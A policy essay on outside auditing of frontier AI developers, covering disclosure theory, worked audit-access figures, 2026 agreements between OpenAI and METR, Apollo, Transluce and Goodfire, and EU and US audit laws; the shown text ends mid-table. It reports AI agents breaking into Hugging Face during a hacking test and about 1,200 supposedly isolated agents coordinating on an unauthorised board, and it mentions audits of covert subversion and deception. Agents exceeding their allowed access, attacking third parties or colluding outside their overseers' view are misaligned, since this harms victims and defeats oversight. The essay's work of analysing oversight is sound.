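*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation for why managers withhold information that would move the share price, even though releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In the model, a manager may have no information, and investors can't tell whether this is the case. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

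For example, suppose half of all developers have run a certain safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Readers can't tell which developers have run it, so a silent developer may have a bad score or none at all. Developers with scores below about 41 will stay silent, and readers will correctly estimate that silent developers, tested and untested together, average about 41. A developer that scored 10 therefore benefits from staying silent, because readers will estimate its score at about 41.

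Let e be the probability that a score exists, with scores measured from 0 to 1. The cut-off x, below which developers stay silent, solves ex² + 2(1 − e)x − (1 − e) = 0. If 90% of developers have run the test, the cut-off falls to about 0.24. As e approaches 1, it falls to zero and every developer discloses its score, as in Grossman and Milgrom.

A rule requiring every developer to run the test would therefore let readers infer more from a missing score, even if the rule didn't require publication. But when a developer can leave an assessment without public notice, as METR allowed in its early 2026 exercise, readers don't know that anything is missing.

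Silence is also a less reliable sign of bad news when disclosure itself would do harm. A company with excellent security may say little about its defences because a description would help attackers. A rating that marks companies down for silence, as AI Lab Watch's did with Google, can be unfair to such a company. Readers can more confidently treat silence as bad news when the developer could have shown the evidence privately to an auditor it trusted but chose not to.

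### An illustrative example

The following example puts these ideas together. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from data.

Suppose a system has a serious fault with probability 0.2. An auditor with the developer's full help finds an existing fault with probability a = 0.8. But the developer withholds the key evidence with probability w, in which case the auditor finds nothing. If the auditor finds the fault, it softens the finding with probability s, and readers then don't recognise the fault as serious. An independent auditor, which has less context, finds and reports an existing fault with probability b = 0.5.

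The chance that the auditor with developer-mediated access reports an existing fault is a(1 − w)(1 − s). Going through the developer produces more reports of faults when this is greater than b, or when

(1 − w)(1 − s) > b/a = 0.625.

If the auditor never softens its findings, going through the developer is better as long as the developer withholds key evidence less than 37.5% of the time. If the auditor softens one finding in ten, that limit falls to about 31%.

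Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault. We call a report "clean" if it mentions no serious fault, and we assume no false alarms, so a system without a serious fault always gets a clean report. If r is the chance that the auditor reports an existing serious fault, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a system with a clean report has one is 0.2(1 − r)/(1 − 0.2r). The table applies this formula to the 1,000 systems.

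| Access | Chance of reporting an existing fault | Faults reported out of 200 | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the developer, nothing withheld or softened | 80% | 160 | 4.8% |
| Through the developer, w = 0.2 and s = 0.1 | 57.6% | 115 | 9.6% |
| Independent | 50% | 100 | 11.1% |
| Through the developer, w = 0.4 and s = 0.2 | 38.4% | 77 | 13.3% |

Going through the developer is better in the second row and worse in the last. A reader who sees only a clean report can't tell which of these rows applies. If the last row applies but she believes the developer withheld nothing, she will estimate the risk at 4.8% when it is 13.3%.

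The threshold also depends on how much an independent auditor can learn. If a law required the developer's engineers to explain their systems to the independent auditor, b might rise to 0.7. The threshold would then be 0.875, and going through the developer would be the worse option even with w = 0.2 and s = 0.1. If the developer's systems were so unusual that b fell to 0.3, the threshold would be 0.375, and going through the developer would be the better option in every row.

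### Adding the cost of leaks

Independent access may make a leak more likely, since the developer has less control over who sees its secrets. Suppose it raises the chance of a serious leak by one percentage point per audit, and that such a leak does twice as much harm as an unreported fault. Independent access then adds expected harm equal to 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 unreported faults per audit.

Every audit carries this cost, but only one system in five has a fault to report. We therefore divide 0.02 by 0.2 and subtract the result, 0.1, from b. The threshold becomes (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.5. More generally, if c is the expected cost of extra leaks per audit and f is the probability of a fault, going through the developer is better when

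(1 − w)(1 − s) > (b − c/f)/a.

With w = 0.4 and s = 0.2, the left side is 0.48, so independent access is still slightly better. If a leak did three times as much harm as an unreported fault, the threshold would fall to about 0.44 and going through the developer would be better.

Leaks matter more when faults are rare. If only one system in twenty had a serious fault, the same loss of 0.02 from leaks would lower the threshold from 0.625 to 0.125, and independent access would be worthwhile only if the developer withheld most of the evidence.

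The result also depends on whose losses we count. A stolen copy of a dangerous model could harm everyone, but a leaked product plan mainly harms the developer. A developer will count both, so it may sincerely judge independent access too risky even when the public would be better off with it. Secure rooms and similar measures could reduce the extra risk, though they might slow the auditor's work.

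### When developers hide the worst faults

So far, the example has assumed that w is the same for every fault. This is its weakest assumption, and the theory gives us reason to doubt it. In Dye's model, managers hide results below a cut-off, so they hide the worst ones. Kofman and Lawarrée's point about penalties suggests the same, since the developer will pay more to hide a fault that would cost it more.

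Suppose three-quarters of serious faults are moderate and a quarter are grave, and the developer withholds evidence of 10% of the moderate faults and 50% of the grave ones. It still withholds evidence of 20% of faults overall, and the auditor working through it still softens one finding in ten, so that auditor still reports 57.6% of all faults. But the auditor now reports about 65% of the moderate faults and only 36% of the grave ones, while the independent auditor reports half of each.

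Going through the developer still produces more reports, but it misses more of the grave faults. If a grave fault does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a moderate one, independent access prevents more harm overall. Clean reports also become misleading, because after one, the chance of any serious fault is still lower with developer-mediated access (9.6%, against 11.1% with independent access), but the chance of a grave fault is higher (3.6% against 2.8%).

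However, a developer may be especially keen to reveal a grave fault to its auditor so that it can be fixed before it causes a disaster. This is more likely if the fault is easy to fix than if fixing it would mean abandoning a product. Grave faults may also be harder to find without the developer's help. If the independent auditor could find only 30% of them, going through the developer would lead to more reported faults of both kinds. A low average rate of withholding is therefore not enough to justify going through the developer, because we would also need to know what it withholds.

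### When the auditor can publish what it was refused

Disclosure of conditions means the auditor may tell readers what access it asked for, what the developer refused and what the published report leaves out. Readers then know that evidence exists and that the auditor did not get it, which removes the ambiguity in Dye's model.

This example uses the worst row of the table, where w = 0.4 and s = 0.2, and assumes at first that developers withhold only by openly refusing requests, and that the auditor notices and publishes every refusal. Developers whose systems have no fault also refuse some requests, for ordinary security reasons, in 10% of audits. Without disclosure, every clean report leaves a 13.3% chance of a fault. With disclosure, a clean report leaves a 5.7% chance if the developer refused nothing and a 50% chance if it refused a request.

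The auditor still reports only 38.4% of existing faults, but another 40% now come with a published refusal. Readers therefore get some warning about 78.4% of faulty systems, compared with 50% under independent access, but they also get a warning about 10% of sound systems. A regulator could respond to a refusal by delaying the release or sending an independent auditor. If nobody acts on refusals, the extra warnings do no good.

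Disclosure helps less when the auditor doesn't know what to ask for. Suppose the auditor notices only half the withholding. Readers then get a warning about 58.4% of faulty systems, which is still better than under independent access in this example, but a clean report without a refusal leaves a 10.4% chance of a fault. An auditor that wants to keep its access might also leave refusals out of its report. And if developers with sound systems refused requests 40% of the time, as often as those with faulty ones, readers who saw a refusal would still put the chance of a fault at the original 20%.

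Publishing refusals could also give the developer more reason to hand over the evidence, because it would know that readers will treat a refusal as bad news. With s still at 0.2, w would have to fall from 0.4 to below about 0.22 for developer-mediated access to beat independent access on reported faults alone. It might not fall that far if the developer expected the evidence to look worse than the refusal.

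Kofman and Lawarrée's random external audits could accompany either disclosure rule. Suppose the developer and auditor still behave as in the worst row, and a second, independent auditor examines a random share of the systems that received clean reports. If the second auditor finds half of the faults that the first missed or softened, it would have to examine about 38% of those systems for the two together to report as many faults as independent audits of every system would. The share would have to be larger if the missed faults were unusually hard to find, but it could be smaller if the chance of a second audit made the developer withhold less.

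## What has happened when AI developers controlled the access?

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside auditors much deeper access than they usually got. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators who should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, and days later OpenAI said assessors should also have "editorial independence".

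AI developers have twice promised outside evaluation without setting its terms. On 22 September OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before launch. It named no partner and set no conditions of access, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. A week later President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the signatories left open how to conduct the evaluations.

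The pledges dealt with two of the five powers, opening the systems and approving what the auditor publishes. The companies still chose their auditors, and Anthropic paid its own. "Employee-like" was also a loose standard, and an auditor needs some rights that employees lack. Employees can usually read internal messages and question colleagues, but many can't see every project, and hardly any can publish what they learn.

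### METR's assessment of four developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. This access included the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The companies also shared unpublished information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going.

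METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, but METR wrote the public report and controlled its conclusions.

METR assessed companies rather than single models, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is due. This removes one source of pressure, because no launch depends on the report. METR could test the models' abilities itself, but it relied more on the companies for information about how staff used and monitored AI.

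Donors also paid for the work, so METR was more independent than auditors were under most later arrangements, though a company could still stop taking part without anyone noticing.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. The three had to reconstruct what the agents had done, and why, from records that OpenAI held.

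The original plan was for the investigators to spend two days on site. They noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, which invited them back twice. Reuters reported that they spent six days there in total, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

The gaps may have been innocent. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Any company would struggle to collect all of that quickly. OpenAI also allowed a second visit, which it could have refused. Still, the investigators got the fuller record because they noticed something was missing.

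Even six days was short for so much material. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together. More time would have helped with the first problem but probably not much with the second.

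OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave. But they also disclosed that they had worried a report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

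That disclosure is more troubling than the redactions because the worry is also about whether other auditors will be invited. If OpenAI came to regret letting METR and Redwood in, another developer might refuse to admit any outside investigators after the next incident, and the public would learn nothing. More secure funding for auditors would not remove this worry, but requiring developers to admit investigators after a serious incident would remove most of it.

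Readers can't tell how much the worry changed. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing such a worry, which few auditors do. But emphasis and tone matter in a report on such a complicated incident, because most readers will rely on the summary.

### Faculty and the talks over publication

Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic chose Faculty and is paying for the evaluation. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, so a harsh report could cost it more than the evaluation fee. But a business with a large owner can probably survive losing one client, while a small non-profit might not.

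Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report." Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it when it named Faculty.

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, three weeks after Altman's pledge. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

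Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firm learned how Anthropic's models operate and the two sides built a working relationship.

This amounts to a probation period, which gives a new auditor a reason to please Anthropic while it is forming its habits. It also affects which firms become established auditors, since a firm whose early reports upset Anthropic might never become one. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, Anthropic will have chosen the auditor, paid it, given it access to the systems and approved its report.

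OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Redaction is a narrower power than approval, but how much narrower depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers everything an auditor learns at the company, the company can remove nearly anything it dislikes without claiming a right to edit.

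Trade secrets and safety evidence can also be the same material, as a person with knowledge of earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters. For example, details of how a developer rewards a model during training may be valuable to a rival and may also be the best evidence of why the model learned to deceive its users.

The companies worry that evaluators who work inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. The measures under discussion included having the developer's employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Both would probably reduce leaks. But an observer learns which leads the auditor is following, and an employee with a complaint is unlikely to raise it while the observer is present. Barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once makes it harder to compare the companies and leaves the auditor more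 dependent on the company it is working with.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter calling for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

### Three dismissals

Employees who help auditors can also face pressure. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn who, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, were safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face report. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of the three said they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

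One of the three, Mikita Balesni, later described his last week at the company. He had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. Altman had already made a public commitment, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He wrote that nobody had a good answer.

An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right. Each may be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an auditor something the auditor needed to know. OpenAI needs such rules, because an employee who decides alone what to share could expose users' data or details that would help an attacker.

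Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other staff will probably become more careful. An engineer who remembers a missing log now has to consider whether she could lose her job for mentioning it. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an auditor would reduce that fear. In its next agreements, OpenAI relied heavily on deciding which staff an auditor could talk to.

### The November agreements

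On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general had just sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and, as thezvi pointed out, did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

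Each organisation has a different job. Apollo is to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Transluce is to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to monitor training runs and help debug them.

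The table sets out the main terms.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with six staff | Unclear | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Unclear |
| Systems opened | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant code and data, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Model internals, including during training runs |
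| Staff contact | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Unclear | Researchers who can explain the material | Embedded researchers whose main audience is OpenAI's own staff |
| Payment | Unclear; Apollo generally asks for a market rate | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice |
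| Internal-only models | Access to some unreleased models; limits on publishing unclear | Unclear | Access to at least one, but no publication of results about it | Unclear |
| Route of appeal | OpenAI's general dispute procedure | OpenAI's general dispute procedure | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee, which Transluce can also approach directly | OpenAI's general dispute procedure |

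Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. It will publish some of what it learns, but it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire presumably values its independence, but it now also knows that a good relationship with OpenAI could be worth a lot of money.

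### How the terms work in practice

OpenAI's power over unfavourable findings is narrower than some coverage suggested. It can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, as Mother Jones reported. But it also agreed not to conceal data merely because it could make the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo describes the same limit on redactions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

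OpenAI's commitment not to withhold records because they are embarrassing is useful, since Apollo could publicly accuse OpenAI of breaking it. The commitment is weakest when an embarrassing record also contains a trade secret. OpenAI can then cite the trade secret as a permitted reason for withholding the record, and Apollo may not be able to show that embarrassment was the real reason.

The rules on conversations with OpenAI employees are tighter. If an employee OpenAI hasn't authorised approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish information based on what employees told its team unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

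Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this if the monitoring records confirm it. If those records fall outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI against rumour and mistaken memory. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what its staff have disclosed and may be able to guess who disclosed it.

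Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, apart from redactions and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models.

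Judging by the public terms, the bar on publishing findings about unreleased models appears to be the most serious restriction in the four agreements. A developer may use its newest model inside the company for months before the public hears of it. Transluce could find that OpenAI's tests miss deception in such a model and be unable to publish the result.

Transluce will give its complete findings, including any it can't publish, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. It can take disputes there too. How much this helps depends on how diligent the committee is. In a September update, the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) found early warning signs that the non-profit was exercising less oversight than intended under its restructuring agreements, and that it might lack the staff and access to do more. This judgment is provisional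 because, as the campaign acknowledged, much of the relevant information isn't public. If the committee doesn't act on a finding that Transluce can't publish, nobody outside the company will be able to use it.

The agreements are better than METR's May exercise in one respect: the auditors can disclose more about their access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo also secured the right to explain its conditions and limits. It calls this meta-transparency and describes it as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

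### "Employee-like" access and OpenAI's answer

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Transluce also says that the access in its own pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

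Staff messages would matter for an audit because they record what people thought at the time, before anyone prepared for an interview. They also contain personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety. OpenAI could reasonably refuse unlimited access, but it could still allow searches on agreed topics.

METR asked for much more than it got. In October it proposed a broad survey of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote that outsiders would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. It also asked to analyse internal incidents and used Hugging Face as its example, according to thezvi. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR will set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI and METR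 have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on the test's scope.

Mowshowitz also objected that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still welcomed the pilots, because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to accept them. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin considered METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. The three dismissed researchers thought the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

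OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't already on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI had already argued in September that the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing begins.

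Her claim and the critics' complaint are compatible, because the assessors get sensitive technical material but not the access an employee has. A lack of standards explains why the first agreements are cautious and uneven, but it does less to explain why Altman had promised employee-like access two months earlier.

### What consent opened and what it kept closed

The pilots go well beyond OpenAI's earlier practice. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had supported outside tests of early model versions before release, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Those testers mostly learned what a nearly finished model could do. Apollo is supposed to see training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and the behaviour its monitors flagged. With this material, an auditor can investigate why a model behaves as it does and whether anyone noticed the behaviour.

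An outside body without legal powers could not have obtained this material against OpenAI's wishes. The same is true of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's cooperation on the third visit improved the report.

Access on a developer's terms has also led to uncomfortable reports. NPR cites METR's November assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. The assessment raised concern that companies were close to using AI to build more powerful AI without people, and it prompted calls for new regulation. Anthropic is unlikely to have seen those calls as good marketing, but Amodei had himself been warning about the pace of progress, so the assessment is weaker evidence of candour than a report that contradicted the company.

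Most of what the developers withheld was evidence about their own conduct. Auditors could examine models, transcripts and training records, but they had much less chance to learn who had overruled whom, what staff said to each other or whether the company had kept its promises. Two partial exceptions are the Hugging Face investigation and METR's May exercise, in which companies described how they monitored AI internally. For the November pilots, OpenAI granted more of the access needed to test a model than of the access needed to audit a company.

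There is an innocent explanation for some of this. Technical records are easier to put in a secure room than conversations are, and most of these auditors are better at studying models than organisations. But OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit, where an unfavourable finding about conduct could do the most harm.

### Apollo and OpenAI disagree over the scope

In early December one of the pilots led to a public dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had announced a much wider project to find out whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. On 1 October Apollo had argued that embedded evaluators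 need persistent, deep access to check claims about questions like these.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

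The two statements may describe the same facts. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages, and Chen spoke only of initial access, so OpenAI may have given Apollo one training run first and left the rest for later. The order matters because Apollo's team has four months. If OpenAI takes two months to decide whether to share the later material, Apollo will have only two months to study it, even if OpenAI never refuses anything.

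Nightingale's researchers called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result. Such a report would be honest, but a reader might easily think it harmless. One training run can show that a model learned to subvert its overseers, but it can't rule this out for other models or for the same model in daily use.

Apollo's right to talk about its conditions seems to have partly worked, since the public heard about the disagreement months before any final report. But Infobae noted that neither side had identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, and that OpenAI had not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. So readers know that the auditor is dissatisfied, but not what it is missing. They would learn more from a dated list of requests and answers, published during the pilot.

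Chen's complaint about influencing decisions also shows how hard such a right is to use. Apollo has to keep negotiating with OpenAI, the company it criticised, which still decides how much more Apollo will see. As of 5 December nobody had announced a date for Apollo's final report, and Transluce was due to start its six weeks that month.

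## Could auditors get access without the developer's consent, and at what cost?

When Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of their pilot, Apollo could only complain in public and keep negotiating. By contrast, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able since August 2026 to order a developer to provide access to a general-purpose model by a fixed date, and to fine the developer if it refuses.

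### The European Commission's power to open a model

*Article 92* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model for either of two reasons. The Office can check whether the developer is obeying the Act if the information it has requested doesn't settle the matter. It can also investigate risks serious enough to matter across the EU, particularly after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The article doesn't provide for routine checks before release.

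Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission decides what access it needs and sets the deadline. The access may include source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. A developer would have to provide the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September if the Commission ordered it. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a developer can't provide a link too slow to use.

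The Commission also picks the experts, for example from an open call or from its scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared owners, managers or staff, and any contracts with the developer or another AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but doesn't make the final decision.

If the Commission applied this test strictly, it could exclude much of the field, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, which all have agreements with OpenAI. But the regulation requires the Commission to weigh such contracts, and they don't automatically disqualify an auditor. The Commission could also appoint academics.

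Both texts concern access to models, and neither mentions interviews with staff. The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards, and it can separately demand documents. An expert could still have the same access to the model as an employee without being able to question, for example, an engineer who had switched off its monitoring.

The public may also learn little. Experts must keep what they see confidential, and neither text gives them a right to publish or obliges the Commission to publish for them. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, though, it decides what counts as a business secret. It can disclose information over the developer's objection if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. In the November pilots, OpenAI makes the first decision about what is confidential.

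The same law also offers a voluntary route, the Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is no riskier than one already known to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Signatories look for the evaluators themselves and decide what access is "appropriate". Signing therefore commits a developer to giving an auditor access, but not to any particular auditor or terms.

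### Audits that the law requires and the developer buys

American lawmakers have mostly required audits without taking over the choice of auditor. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first US law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build the largest models, and it requires yearly audits starting in 2028. The law otherwise largely follows those of California and New York, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but those states do not require an independent audit.

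The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves much to the developer. The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, as long as the pay doesn't depend on the result and neither has a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act, mainly whether it has written a safety framework and kept to it. Because the developer writes the framework, a company can pass more easily by promising less.

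Under the Senate text, the auditor gets all "materials" reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the same right in the enacted law. A developer could argue that "materials" covers documents but not interviews or tests on a running model. The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, but the Senate text doesn't explicitly require it to list what the developer refused to provide.

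The developer also publishes the report within 30 days and may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe and justify each kind of redaction. State officials receive the redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to see some of them.

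Even so, the Illinois audit would examine whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which none of the company's four November partners is checking. A paid auditor with a narrow legal right to the documents may learn more about this than a respected research group with permission to study one training run.

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed going further in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill. The House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The office of its lead sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, says it would create one national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules.

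For large developers, the bill copies much of the Illinois audit but extends access to records, personnel and systems. For the largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, it adds "independent verification organizations". The Commerce Department would license these organizations to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, as well as whether it follows them.

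A developer would still choose its verifier, though only from the licensed ones. The section on verification doesn't say who pays, but presumably the developer would, since it does the hiring. Several other powers would move away from it:

- The verifier decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same moment. The developer therefore can't negotiate over the wording after seeing a draft unless the verifier chooses to show it one.
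- The report must describe any material limit on scope or access.
- If officials think a redaction goes too far, the responsible official at the Commerce Department can read the original and rule on it.
- That official can also order an extra assessment, to check an earlier finding or after a serious incident.

The power to order an assessment after an incident would probably have applied to the Hugging Face breach in July, because the federal bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident. OpenAI would then have had to admit an assessor whether or not it wanted one. Goyal, Cen and Ho point out that the breach didn't trigger California's reporting rules, because the state counts only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

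The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier loses its licence if models it has approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This resembles Tirole's factory owner, who ties the engineer's pay to the true quality of the parts. This rule will probably also lead verifiers to fill their reports with warnings to protect themselves, making the serious ones harder for readers to pick out.

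A developer that refused access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. Even a company that only just met the bill's spending threshold would be spending about $9 million a day on AI, so the fine alone might not persuade it to open its records before an important launch, though a court order could. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million, equal to 600 days of the American bill's maximum fine.

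Two California bills from 2025 proposed rules for auditors but, as drafted, did not require developers to give anyone access. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

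### Government testers who need an invitation

Government institutes differ from the Illinois auditors in that the developer doesn't pay them and can turn them away. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under voluntary agreements.

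Developers have kept agreeing to testing, probably in part because the institutes have expertise and access to secret information that private auditors lack. But a developer that disliked a result could decline to send its next model. Governments also influence what the testers study because they control the budget. In 2025 the American institute's mandate shifted towards national security, including security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. That work is useful, but it doesn't provide oversight of the American companies that most need it.

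The table sets out who holds each of the five powers under these routes, and under testing that needs no permission.

| Route | Chooses the auditor | Pays | Sets the scope | Opens the systems | Controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation under Article 92 | Commission | Apparently the Commission | Commission, within the Act's two grounds | Developer, under a legal order | Commission |
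| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Depends on the contract | Developer, guided by the Code | Developer, by its own promise | Depends on the contract |
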